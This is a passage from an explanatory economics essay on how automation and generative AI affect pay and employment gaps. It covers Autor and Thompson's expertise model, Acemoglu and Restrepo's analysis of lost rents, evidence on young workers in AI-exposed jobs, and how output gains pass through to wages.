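Most of the experiments tested assistants that suggest text or answer questions and leave the worker to decide how to use the output. Newer AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so workers spend less time writing or coding and more time choosing what to delegate and checking the results. If poor judgement held back the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs, agents could widen gaps in jobs where chat assistants narrowed them. Agents could also narrow those gaps further if their work rarely needs correcting.

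### Output, speed and quality, but rarely pay

Nearly all these results concern output, speed or quality as judged by others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted on Business Data Solutions' page *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), that their data do not show whether wages changed. Cruces and colleagues gave participants supermarket vouchers for good answers, but ranked each person only against others with the same level of education and access to AI, so average payments would have been about equal across the groups however much the assistant narrowed the gap in performance.

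The study of Kenyan entrepreneurs comes closest to measuring pay, because the profit of a small business is largely its owner's income. It is also one of the few that found a wider gap.

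## How removing expert or simple tasks changes who can do a job

The AI experiments measured how a tool changes the output of people who can already do the work. Automation can also change who is able to do it. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two office jobs that computers transformed after 1980. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand, and inventory clerks used to compute prices and compile inventories. Computers took over much of this routine work in both jobs, but pay and employment then moved in opposite directions:

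| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980 but 32% less in 2018. Both occupations lost routine tasks to machines, so a standard task model would predict similar wage changes. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that require specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks mostly had to count, stock and weigh things.

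### Expertise as a barrier to entry

In Autor and Thompson's model, expertise is the know-how a worker must have to do a task at all. Each task has a difficulty between 0 and 1, each worker has a level of expertise on the same scale, and a worker can do every task up to that level and none above it. Each job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do but machines cannot.

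In Autor and Thompson's model, workers must do all the tasks in their job that machines haven't taken over. They don't model why employers bundle tasks this way, but they give the example of travel expenses. Professionals file their own claims, even though this doesn't require their training, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

Machines take over expert tasks in order of difficulty, and can currently do all those up to level I. A worker with expertise e can then hold a job whose hardest task has difficulty h if

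h ≤ max(e, I)

Suppose h is 0.4 for inventory clerks and 0.8 for accounting clerks, and I rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Machines can now do every expert task of an inventory clerk, so anybody can take the job. People who move into it gain, but its wage drops to that of other jobs that need no expertise, so the existing clerks lose. Accounting clerks have lost only some of their easier tasks. They produce more in the time this frees up, and their wages rise because few people can do the remaining tasks.

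This result holds only if demand for each job's output is elastic, meaning that customers buy a lot more when it gets cheaper. Otherwise, higher productivity could lower accounting clerks' pay, as in the earlier example where the price fell from $10 to $4.

The model explains the growth in inventory clerks better than the decline in accounting clerks. Removing an easy task raises a job's average difficulty but doesn't disqualify anyone, because everyone in the job could already do its hardest task. In the model, the number of accounting clerks therefore stays the same and falls only relative to employment in jobs that have become easier to enter. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may also have declined because more productive clerks met the demand for bookkeeping.

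### Measuring expertise from word frequencies

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed to measure the expertise of thousands of tasks. They assumed that experts use specialised words for things that other people rarely discuss, so that a task description containing such words probably describes expert work. Each word's score is

100 − 10 · (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is how often the word occurs per million words of American school and college reading, with a lower weight for words that occur in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance", which is almost 1,000 times rarer, scores 69.5. The weighting separates "elasticity", which is mostly found in economics, from "pernicious", which is also rare but could appear anywhere.

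A task's score is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks. Proofreaders are at the 25th percentile and electricians at the 75th.

On its own, the measure would rate "mop" as an expert word, so Autor and Thompson limit such errors with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. It also underrates executives, whose official task descriptions are full of plain phrases like "prepare plans". Still, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and much of this relationship remains after controlling for workers' education.

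### Which tasks disappeared

The US government described the tasks in each occupation in 1977 and again, in different words, in 2018. Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in the same occupation in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match there in 1977. They chose the cut-off for a match after checking 600 pairs by hand.

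The effect of removing tasks on an occupation's expertise is the average score of the 1977 tasks that survived minus the average score of all 1977 tasks. File clerks, for example, no longer punch data onto cards. This was one of their simpler tasks, so losing it raised their average score. But they now enter data into computers, which scores even lower and brought the average back down. Both tasks are data entry, so the method sometimes counts an old task done with new equipment as a new task.

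### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared changes in expertise with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018 in 303 occupations that cover almost all American workers. When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. When its number of tasks grew by 10%, pay and employment both rose, by about 3% and 14%. More tasks seem to increase demand for an occupation's workers, while higher expertise limits how many people can do the job.

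These are averages with many exceptions. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation.

Tasks can also disappear for reasons other than automation. To estimate automation's effect more closely, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those removed by 2018. Pay rose relative to other occupations where they predicted a gain in expertise, and fell where they predicted a loss. This could also explain why average pay in routine jobs dropped so little. Danieli instead attributes the small drop to gains for less skilled workers within those jobs.

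The evidence on employment is weaker. In this test, the predicted change in expertise had almost no effect on employment across all occupations. The expected effect appears only if the analysis leaves out telephone operators and the operators of lathes, textile machines and office machines, whose jobs nearly vanished. Autor and Thompson exclude them because their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. The model therefore can't predict employment in occupations like these, where automation removed nearly all the jobs.

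### Average pay and pay gaps

All these results concern average pay in an occupation. In the model, everyone qualified for a job produces the same amount and earns the same wage, so it makes no prediction about pay gaps inside the job.

In real occupations, pay gaps depend partly on who holds the job. If log pay rises in a straight line with skill θ, the variance of log pay in the occupation is

v = α² · Var(θ)

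where α is the return to skill. The first part falls if technology replaces skill, but the second part can rise at the same time if the job opens to a wider range of people.

Suppose three inventory clerks have skills of 4, 5 and 6, and each unit of skill adds 20% to pay. A machine then takes over the hardest task, which lowers the return to 10% and lets in three people with skills of 1, 2 and 3:

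| Skill | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not qualified | $12.00 |
| 2 | Not qualified | $13.20 |
| 3 | Not qualified | $14.52 |
| 4 | $20.00 | $15.97 |
| 5 | $24.00 | $17.57 |
| 6 | $28.80 | $19.33 |

Among the original clerks, the ratio of the best clerk's pay to the worst clerk's falls from 1.44 to 1.21. But the ratio of the highest to the lowest pay in the whole occupation rises from 1.44 to 1.61, and the variance of log pay rises by about 20%.

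New workers entering an occupation do not always widen its measured pay gap. If 40 people with a skill of 1 had joined instead, the workers at the 10th and 90th percentiles would both be newcomers earning $12, so the 90/10 ratio would be 1.

When low performers leave, measured pay gaps can narrow even if nobody's pay changes. Suppose four accounting clerks earn $16, $20, $24 and $28. Software takes over the basic bookkeeping, and the firm lets go of the two lowest-paid clerks. The ratio of highest to lowest pay drops from 1.75 to 1.17, although the remaining clerks earn the same as before. Average pay rises from $22 to $26, which would also look like a rise in the value of accounting clerks' expertise.

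Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who holds a job from changes in what the same kind of worker earns. Both seem to have contributed, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell how much each did.

Average expertise and the return to skill can also move in opposite directions. Of the 12 broad occupation groups that Autor and Thompson compare, clerical and administrative jobs had the largest rise in expertise. Yet Danieli found that after 1997 the return to skill fell most sharply in administrative jobs. Both findings can hold if clerks now need to know more to get the job but differ less in how well they do it.

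### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

If AI takes over the expert tasks in some jobs, the model predicts that people with less training, including young people, will find it easier to enter those jobs. But so far, most of the evidence shows young people's employment in them weakening.

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable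 gap.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than know-how that comes from practice. The knowledge young people bring to a job is mostly codified.

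They do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education level, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in two public American data sources. Relative to other jobs and older workers, employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 16% in administrative data and 12% in a household survey. In the survey, the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, while the number in other jobs grew. The survey result almost disappears when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, however many people it contains.

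Meng and Chen found relative declines of similar size after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. In those years, exposed industries also employed fewer older workers, which has not happened this time. Young workers may be the first to suffer whenever employers in these industries become cautious about hiring.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should help identify the cause, but such studies disagree. According to AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopters while senior employment kept growing.

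For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to official employment records. They found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired and kept as many young workers as comparable workplaces that did not.

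The two studies measure different things. A firm that recruits specialists to integrate AI may be reorganising its work much more than one that only encourages chatbot use. The Danish records also end in December 2024, whereas nearly all of the decline in Meng and Chen's household survey came after June 2025. The Danish results are therefore evidence against chatbots causing the early decline, but they can't rule out an effect of later, more capable AI systems.

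Some evidence also suggests that AI tools make some jobs easier to enter. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared. They moved especially into IT support and clerical work, which don't require formal qualifications. This fits the idea that chatbots supply missing expertise, although some people may have started using a chatbot because their new job called for it. Meng and Chen also cite a study which found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

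Swedish evidence suggests that AI can change who gets hired without reducing overall employment. Researchers writing in ProMarket used records for the whole Swedish population and 4.6 million job advertisements. They attribute the general fall in job openings to monetary policy, but conclude that AI has changed whom employers choose.

Autor and Thompson's model is consistent with weaker junior hiring only if AI has mainly taken over the simpler tasks that employers used to give beginners, such as first drafts and routine checks. Even then the fit is loose, because in the model everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, so there is no separate junior role for a machine to replace. The model also predicts higher pay when simple tasks disappear, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have so far adjusted the number of workers rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and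 shares.

### How fewer juniors would affect measured pay gaps

Suppose an occupation has 20 juniors earning $20 an hour and 80 experienced workers earning $30. If the number of juniors falls to 16, a drop roughly the size of the gap in the American payroll data, and nobody's pay changes, the variance of log pay falls by about 13%. Average pay rises from $28 to $28.33.

The 90/10 ratio stays at 1.5 because the worker at the 10th percentile is still a junior. But if the occupation had started with 11 juniors and 89 experienced workers, losing two juniors would have reduced the ratio from 1.5 to 1, because juniors would then make up less than a tenth of the workforce.

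Where most workers are juniors, hiring fewer of them widens the spread of pay instead. If a call centre with 80 juniors and 20 experienced staff cut the juniors to 64, the variance of log pay would rise by about 13%, because the workforce would be more evenly divided between the two wages.

In occupations where juniors are a minority, weaker hiring since 2022 should have narrowed measured pay gaps even if AI had no effect on the return to skill. Studies that follow the same workers avoid this problem, but they leave out the young people who were never hired.

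## How automation removes the best-paid jobs within a group of similar workers

Firms sometimes automate a job mainly because the person doing it is expensive. In nineteenth-century canneries, specialised tinsmiths sealed the cans and had a lot of bargaining power, which led James Cox to develop a mechanical capper that unorganised workers could operate for ordinary pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who used the case in a 2023 presentation, note that the machine was less productive than the tinsmiths but still replaced some of them. After the capper arrived, around 1870, cannery wages went from two clusters, one high and one low, to a single cluster.

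In their 2025 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that after 1980, machines took over many of the jobs across the American economy that paid rents, meaning wages above what similar workers earned elsewhere. They argue that people who would have held those jobs ended up earning about as much as similar workers.

### Why firms automate high-rent jobs first

The model divides workers into groups. Everyone in a group is equally good at any given task, but some tasks pay more than others. A worker who does task x earns

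wₓ = w · μₓ

where w is the group's base wage and μₓ is the rent, written as a multiple of the base wage. Some tasks pay no rent, so their μ is 1. If the base wage is $20 and a task has a μ of 1.5, it pays $30. Everyone would prefer a $30 job, but there are too few to go round, so workers get them by chance.

If a worker makes ψₓ units an hour and a new machine can make each unit for cₓ, the firm automates the task when the machine costs no more than the worker:

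w · μₓ/ψₓ ≥ cₓ

If two jobs pay $20 and $30 an hour, and a machine can do either for $25 an hour, the firm would automate only the $30 job, even though both workers are equally capable.

High-rent jobs could also disappear first because inventors happened to build machines for them. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that inventions are neutral within each group. Let F(μ | S) be the share of the group's employment in a set of tasks S that pays a rent above μ. T is the set of all the group's tasks, N the tasks that machines have newly become able to do, and A the tasks that firms choose to automate. Neutrality means that

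F(μ | N) = F(μ | T) for every μ

and that, among the tasks in N, rents are unrelated to how productive workers or machines are. If firms automate some but not all of the tasks in N, the paper's Proposition 3 follows:

F(μ | A) > F(μ | T) for every μ above 1

The automated jobs paid higher rents than the group's jobs in general. Neutrality is sufficient for this result but not necessary, because firms could still favour automating high-rent jobs even if inventions leaned slightly towards low-rent ones.

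### A U-shaped pattern of wage changes

Suppose ten similar workers earn the wages in the table below. New machines can do five of their jobs: two that pay $20 and the ones that pay $24, $28 and $30. The invention is roughly neutral, because on average these five jobs pay $24.40 and all ten pay $24.20. The machines cost $25 for each hour of work they replace, so firms automate only the $28 and $30 jobs.

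In this simplified example, both displaced workers take jobs that pay no rent, though in the full model some displaced workers find another job with a rent. The two workers' arrival lowers the base wage by 10%. Because rents are fixed multiples of the base wage, pay in every remaining job also falls by 10%.

| Rank in the group, from the lowest paid | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $20 | $18.00 | −10% |
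| 5 | $22 | $18.00 | −18% |
| 6 | $24 | $18.00 | −25% |
| 7 | $26 | $19.80 | −24% |
| 8 | $28 | $21.60 | −23% |
| 9 | $30 | $23.40 | −22% |
| 10 | $32 | $28.80 | −10% |

These changes form a U when plotted against rank. The lowest-paid workers had no rents, so their pay falls only as much as the base wage. The ranks above them lose more because there are fewer high-rent jobs. The top rank again loses only 10%, because no machine can do the $32 job.

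Proposition 4 is the general version. Let w(p) be the wage at percentile p of the group, and M the share of the group in jobs without rents. Then

Δ ln w(p) = Δ ln w for p up to M

Δ ln w(p) < Δ ln w for p between M and 1

At the very top of the group, the wage change again equals Δ ln w if inventions are neutral and machines can't do some of the group's tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo showed in their presentation that if firms had mostly automated low-rent jobs instead, wages in the middle of the group would have risen relative to the base wage. The pattern of wage changes across the group therefore gives some information about which jobs disappeared.

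The table compares pay at each rank, and a worker's rank can change. The worker who lost the $30 job now earns $18, a drop of 40%. The worker in the $26 job took a pay cut of only 10% and moved up from seventh place to ninth.

The ratio of the ninth-ranked wage to the first-ranked wage falls from 1.5 to 1.3, and the variance of log pay falls by about 24%. But the ratio of the highest to the lowest wage is still 1.6, and the gap between the top worker and the next one has widened. The proposition guarantees only that higher wages move closer to those at the bottom. The loss of rents can even raise the variance. If eight of the ten workers had started at $24 and two at $20, losing three of the $24 jobs would have left five workers at each wage and raised the variance of log pay by 56%.

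Nobody in the example gains. Pay becomes more equal because it falls for everyone but falls more for the better-paid workers. Skill replacement, by contrast, can raise the pay of weaker workers because it makes them more productive.

### Measuring task displacement

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo again compared 500 groups of American workers, using census data for 1980 and a large official survey for 2015 to 2017. They had no direct record of the tasks each group lost, so they estimated task displacement by adding up three factors across 49 industries:

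D = Σ (share of the group's work in the industry) × (the group's concentration in the industry's routine jobs) × (share of the industry's routine work that machines took over)

For example, suppose a group does 30% of its work in one industry, where it is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as other workers. If machines take over 20% of that industry's routine work, this adds 9 percentage points to the group's displacement.

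The last factor is based on the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much of each industry's decline in labour share was associated with its use of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These technologies account for about half of the differences in that decline between industries. By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few.

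Estimating lost tasks from a fall in the labour share also requires an assumption about rents. Losing well-paid jobs reduces the labour share more, so a given fall implies fewer lost tasks if the lost jobs were well paid. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automated jobs paid 35% more than average, which is close to what they later find. Without this adjustment, measured displacement would be 35% higher and all the effects per point of displacement about a quarter smaller.

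### What happened to pay inside the groups

Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth at every percentile. With 10 percentage points more task displacement, wages were about 16% lower between the 5th and 40th percentiles of the group and 25% to 30% lower between the 70th and 90th. The effect at the 99th percentile was about as small as at the bottom, which matches the U-shaped pattern that the model predicts.

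Acemoglu and Restrepo use the 30th percentile to measure the base wage because the flat part of the U suggests that workers below that percentile earned no rents. After they control for education, gender, changes in industries and the group's share of manufacturing jobs, 10 points of displacement lower the base wage by 15.3%. They attribute a further 3.7% fall in average pay, about a fifth of the total loss, to lost rents.

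In the model, lost rents add one term to the wage equation for a group:

−(μ_A/μ − 1) · D

Here μ_A is the average rent in the automated jobs and μ is the average rent in all the group's jobs. If D is 10% and this term is −3.7%, the automated jobs must have paid 37% more than the group's average job.

These effects are relative to groups that lost fewer tasks. They don't mean that pay fell by 16% in absolute terms, because growth from automation also raised everyone's wages. Pay within the exposed groups was levelled down, because workers near the bottom lost ground to other groups and those higher up lost even more.

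High pay could also have compensated for bad conditions. Firms have the same reason to automate a job that pays $30 because it is dangerous as one that pays $30 because of a union contract. To separate the two, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey in which workers reported their hours, comfort, security and autonomy, how meaningful their work was, and whether they would take a pay cut for better conditions. Removing the part of wages related to job quality reduced the estimated loss of rents from 3.7% to 2.8%. But the survey measured quality only by industry, so the adjustment would miss differences within an industry, such as extra pay for the night shift in a factory where other people work days.

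A minimum wage could produce part of the pattern by keeping the lowest wages from falling. But the U remained in estimates that controlled for how many of a group's workers earned less than the federal minimum in 1980 and for the decline of unions in the industries where the group worked. It also remained in estimates that left out groups with low average pay.

The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern, and it depends on which wage percentile serves as the base wage. With the 20th percentile instead of the 30th, the estimated loss of rents falls to 1.9%, or 0.7% after adjusting for job quality, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. With the 40th percentile, the estimated loss is 4.1% before that adjustment. For groups with university degrees, the estimate is close to the overall one but too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

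### Tracking moves out of high-rent jobs

Pay inside a group could narrow for reasons other than the loss of rents, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether exposed groups moved out of high-rent jobs. They gave each type of job a fixed rent and calculated how the group's average would change as its workers moved between jobs. Since nobody observes rents directly, they used four substitutes:

| Sign that a job pays a rent | Effect of 10 points more displacement | Implied extra rent in automated jobs |
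|---|---|---|
| It paid more in 1980 than the group's other jobs | Average rent falls by 3.9% | 39% |
| People who lose such jobs earn much less in their next one | Average rent falls by 2.0% | 20% |
| People rarely leave it for another employer | Monthly rate of such moves rises by 0.15 points | 28% |
| People rarely quit it to become unemployed | Monthly rate of such quits rises by 0.03 points | 45% |

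Their central estimate is that automated jobs paid 35% more than the exposed group's average job.

The figures on lost jobs compare each person's pay before and after losing the job, for 37,355 workers who had been in their old job for at least a year. This avoids mistaking an able person's high pay for a rent. The figures on quitting help to separate rents from compensation for bad conditions, because people hold on to a job that pays a rent but have no particular reason to stay in one that pays extra only because it is unpleasant.

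In their presentation, Acemoglu and Restrepo also cite a study by Braxton and Taska in which earnings fell 30% for workers who lost their jobs because of new technology and 5% for other displaced workers.

However, none of these measures fully separates rents from specialised skill. A machinist who knows one kind of lathe very well may be worth $30 an hour in a factory that uses it and $20 anywhere else. She would be unlikely to quit and would take a large pay cut if the factory automated her job, but the extra $10 would reflect her skill rather than a rent.

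### Higher inequality between groups

Automation narrowed pay gaps inside exposed groups but widened the gaps between groups. Using their full model, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Without the loss of rents, it would explain 42%. The 52% estimate covers only differences in average wages between the 500 groups, although Dizikes (2026), in the MIT News article *Study*, describes it as a share of the growth in income inequality.

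The loss of rents matters more for low-paid groups than these percentages suggest:

| Estimated effect of automation on real wages, 1980–2016 | Through base wages | Through lost rents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a university degree | −2.4% | −5.6% | −8.0% |
| Women without a university degree | +2.4% | −4.6% | −2.2% |
| All workers | +4.5% | −4.1% | +0.5% |

Workers displaced by automation compete for other groups' tasks, which spreads about 60% of the loss in base wages to those groups. But losing high-rent jobs doesn't make a group cheaper to hire in its other jobs, so the exposed group bears the whole loss of rents itself.

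### Why removing rents can be inefficient

In this model, getting rid of overpaid (high-rent) jobs makes the economy less efficient, because these jobs already employ too few people. Firms hire until an extra worker's output is worth no more than the wage, so the last worker in a job paying $24 an hour produces $24 of value an hour, while the last worker in a $20 job produces $20. Moving people from the first job to the second therefore reduces total output.

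Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of a worker who could either weld or make deliveries. Suppose welding pays $24 an hour, of which $4 is a rent, and deliveries pay $20. If a machine can do the welding for $22 an hour, the firm saves $2 an hour by buying it, and the welder moves to deliveries. The economy now gets $24 of welding and $20 of deliveries but spends $22 on the machine, which leaves $22 an hour, compared with $24 before. The firm gains $2 and the worker loses $4, so the economy loses $2.

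Automation would still make the economy richer if the machine cost less than $20. It is wasteful only when the machine costs more than the worker could produce elsewhere but less than the wage. If the extra $4 compensated the welder for burns and fumes, moving to deliveries would spare her those, so the machine would be worth buying at any price below $24.

For the whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings from automation raised productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 3.0% between 1980 and 2016. Moving workers out of high-rent jobs lowered it by 2.7%, which leaves a gain of 0.3%. The lost rents therefore offset about 90% of the gains. A simplified version of their formula shows what this figure depends on:

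share of gains lost = r / [(1 + r) · π]

Here r is the extra rent in automated jobs and π is the cost saving from automating a task. When r is 35% and π is 30%, the share is 86%, close to the full model's result.

The often-quoted estimate that lost rents offset 60% to 90% of the gains comes from setting r at either 20% or 35%, so it doesn't cover the full range of uncertainty. With an r of 50%, which Acemoglu and Restrepo also try, the losses exceed the gains and automation lowers productivity by about 0.5%. They also assume that all automation, including software, cuts costs by 30%, which is an estimate for industrial robots. If the true saving were 60%, lost rents would offset only about 43% of the gains. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

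### How much depends on fixed rents and demographic groups

In the model, rents don't respond to the threat of automation. But the welder in the example might accept $21 an hour to keep her job, leaving the firm no reason to buy the $22 machine. The ratio of her pay to a delivery driver's would then fall from 1.2 to 1.05, with no loss of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo recognise that their conclusion about inefficiency requires rents to be at least partly rigid. As evidence of this rigidity, they note that their two methods give similar results. The method based on moves between jobs holds rents fixed, while the percentile method would also pick up pay cuts for people who stayed. If such cuts had been common, the percentile method should have found a larger loss. However, the estimates based on moves range from 20% to 45%, which is wide enough that some cuts could have gone unnoticed.

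The groups are also defined by demographics rather than occupation, so a welder and a delivery driver of the same age, sex, education and ethnic background belong to the same group. If all welders earn $24 and all drivers earn $20, automating welding jobs can narrow the pay gap in the group without changing pay differences among welders or among drivers. The results are therefore not direct evidence that automation narrows pay gaps within occupations.

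Some of the narrowing in pay probably occurred within occupations, because rents also differ between industries. If a car manufacturer pays its clerks more than shops do and then automates their work, pay among clerks becomes more equal. The estimate based on people who lost their jobs hardly changes when Acemoglu and Restrepo measure rents by industry alone, which suggests moves between industries were important. They don't report how pay changed within each occupation.

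The measure of displacement assumes that machines took over only routine tasks, and that within an industry they displaced every group from those tasks at the same rate. The main results don't depend on exactly which jobs count as routine. Counting the most routine quarter or two-fifths of occupations, instead of a third, still gives a clear loss of rents. But if firms first automated the routine jobs of well-paid men, for instance, the measure would understate how much work those men lost and overstate how much others lost.

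### Telling lost rents from skill replacement

The U-shape also depends on an assumption about skill. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow some members of a group to be more productive than others, but assume that the more productive always earn more and that their advantage stays the same. Wage changes at each percentile then reflect only rents and the base wage. If technology had replaced skill, that advantage would have shrunk, which would have lowered wages at higher percentiles.

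Skill replacement can produce a similar U-shaped pattern. In the earlier example of Danieli's model, pay fell for Cara and Dan but not for Ann, the least skilled, or Eve, the most skilled. If all five workers belonged to one demographic group, economists could mistake the pattern for a loss of rents.

Timing helps to separate the two explanations. Using the percentile method, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that about 80% of the loss of rents occurred between 1980 and 1990, and the loss after 1990 is too small to distinguish from zero. With measures based on moves between jobs, the share in the 1980s is about 60%. Their model can explain this timing, since firms should automate the jobs with the highest rents first, though Acemoglu and Restrepo call the evidence suggestive. In Danieli's data, by contrast, the return to skill in routine jobs kept falling long after 1990. Lost rents therefore probably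 do not explain most of the narrowing in routine jobs after 1990.

Danieli also finds that high earners in one kind of work tended to be high earners in another, which supports the skill explanation. Using schooling to estimate the return to skill supports it too, because rents unrelated to schooling would average out of the estimate. But if better-educated clerks held more of the high-rent jobs, losing those jobs would look like a fall in the return to skill.

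Even Danieli's results for people who stayed in routine work don't rule this out, because those people stayed in the same broad category of occupations but not necessarily with the same employer. Someone who lost a well-paid clerical job at a manufacturer and found a worse-paid one in a shop would count as having stayed.

A better test would follow workers and their employers before and after a firm adopted a new technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo recommend such data for future research. Records of each worker's output would help too, because pay among those who stay can also narrow if the threat of automation forces some of them to give up rents:

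| Explanation | Output gap among people who keep the same job | Pay gap among people who keep the same job | Pay of people who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology replaces skill | Narrows | Narrows | Depends on what their skill is worth elsewhere |
| Firms automate high-rent jobs | No change | No change | Falls towards the base wage |
| The threat of automation reduces rents | No change | Narrows | Few people lose their jobs |

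More than one of these can happen at once. The tinsmiths in the canneries had both a specialised skill and bargaining power, and the mechanical capper reduced the value of both, so it is impossible to tell from wages alone how much of their lost pay had been a rent.

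## Whether more equal output has led to more equal pay

Most experiments with AI found narrower gaps in output. Pay gaps would narrow by just as much under the competitive benchmark, but few employers pay in strict proportion to output. Pass-through is economists' term for how much a change in a worker's productivity changes her pay. If a worker's output rises by 10% and her pay rises by 4%, pass-through is 40%.

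### When pay follows output

Pass-through from output to pay is high if pay depends directly on what each person produces, as it does for the Yokohama taxi drivers, who keep a share of their fares. It is lower if the employer can't tell who produced what. A call centre can count the issues each agent resolves, but a law firm can't easily judge how much each lawyer contributed to a joint memo, especially if software wrote the first draft.

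Competition between employers also affects whether higher output raises pay. Suppose an AI assistant raises the value of a call centre agent's work from $20 to $26 an hour. If every call centre has one, a rival could offer her $25 and still make a profit, so her employer has to pay more to keep her. If only her employer has it, her work is still worth $20 elsewhere, and the employer can keep most of the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard also expect the effect on pay to depend on whether workers or firms introduce the tool. They add that some workers may value a chatbot because it makes the job more pleasant, so an employer could attract them without raising pay.

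Employers can also redesign the job. If an assistant makes all agents equally fast at routine calls, the firm may give the most difficult complaints to its best agents and pay them extra. The pay gap then remains because the agents no longer do the same work.

### One narrowing of output under three pay systems

Take the earlier example of two support agents who resolve 2 and 3 issues an hour. An AI assistant raises the weaker agent's output to 2.6, so the output ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.15. Each issue is worth $10 to their employer. What happens to their pay depends on how the employer sets it:

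| Pay system | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of $10 per issue | $20 → $26 | $30 → $30 | 1.5 → 1.15 |
| Salary scale based on years of service | $20 → $20 | $30 → $30 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Collective agreement with equal rises in dollars | $20 → $23 | $30 → $33 | 1.5 → 1.43 |

Under the piece rate, the weaker agent receives the whole $6 gain. On the salary scale, the stronger agent earns more because she has been there longer, and the employer keeps the $6. Under the collective agreement, the union wins all $6 for its members and divides it equally. Total pay is the same as under the piece rate, but the pay ratio hardly falls. If the union had instead negotiated a 12% rise for everybody, the ratio would not have changed.

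Salary scales and collective agreements may only delay the effect on pay. The employer in the example might eventually stop paying so much extra for experience, because new agents with the assistant are nearly as productive as experienced ones. A study that finds no change in pay after a year or two therefore can't rule out a later change.

Pay doesn't always keep up with productivity, even over decades. In *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026) used data on European industries from 1995 to 2020 and found a wider gap between productivity and wages where firms used more robots. This is evidence about average pay, and the gap is not surprising if the robots produced much of the extra output. Still, it means that output per worker is a poor guide to pay once machines do part of the work.

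### Pay gaps in exposed occupations before ChatGPT

Some evidence on pay inside occupations predates generative AI. Georgieff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality*, studied 36 occupations in 19 OECD countries, comparing each occupation's exposure to AI with the change in its 90/10 ratio of hourly pay between 2014 and 2018. An occupation counted as exposed if it relied on the abilities in which AI had made the most progress.

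Pay gaps shrank in most occupations, and they shrank most in those exposed to AI, including managers, business professionals, and scientists and engineers. According to the OECD's summary of the study, *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?*, one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the difference between sales workers and managers, was associated with 1.5 percentage points lower growth in the 90/10 ratio. The effect is small. A ratio that would otherwise have stayed at 2 would have fallen to 1.97.

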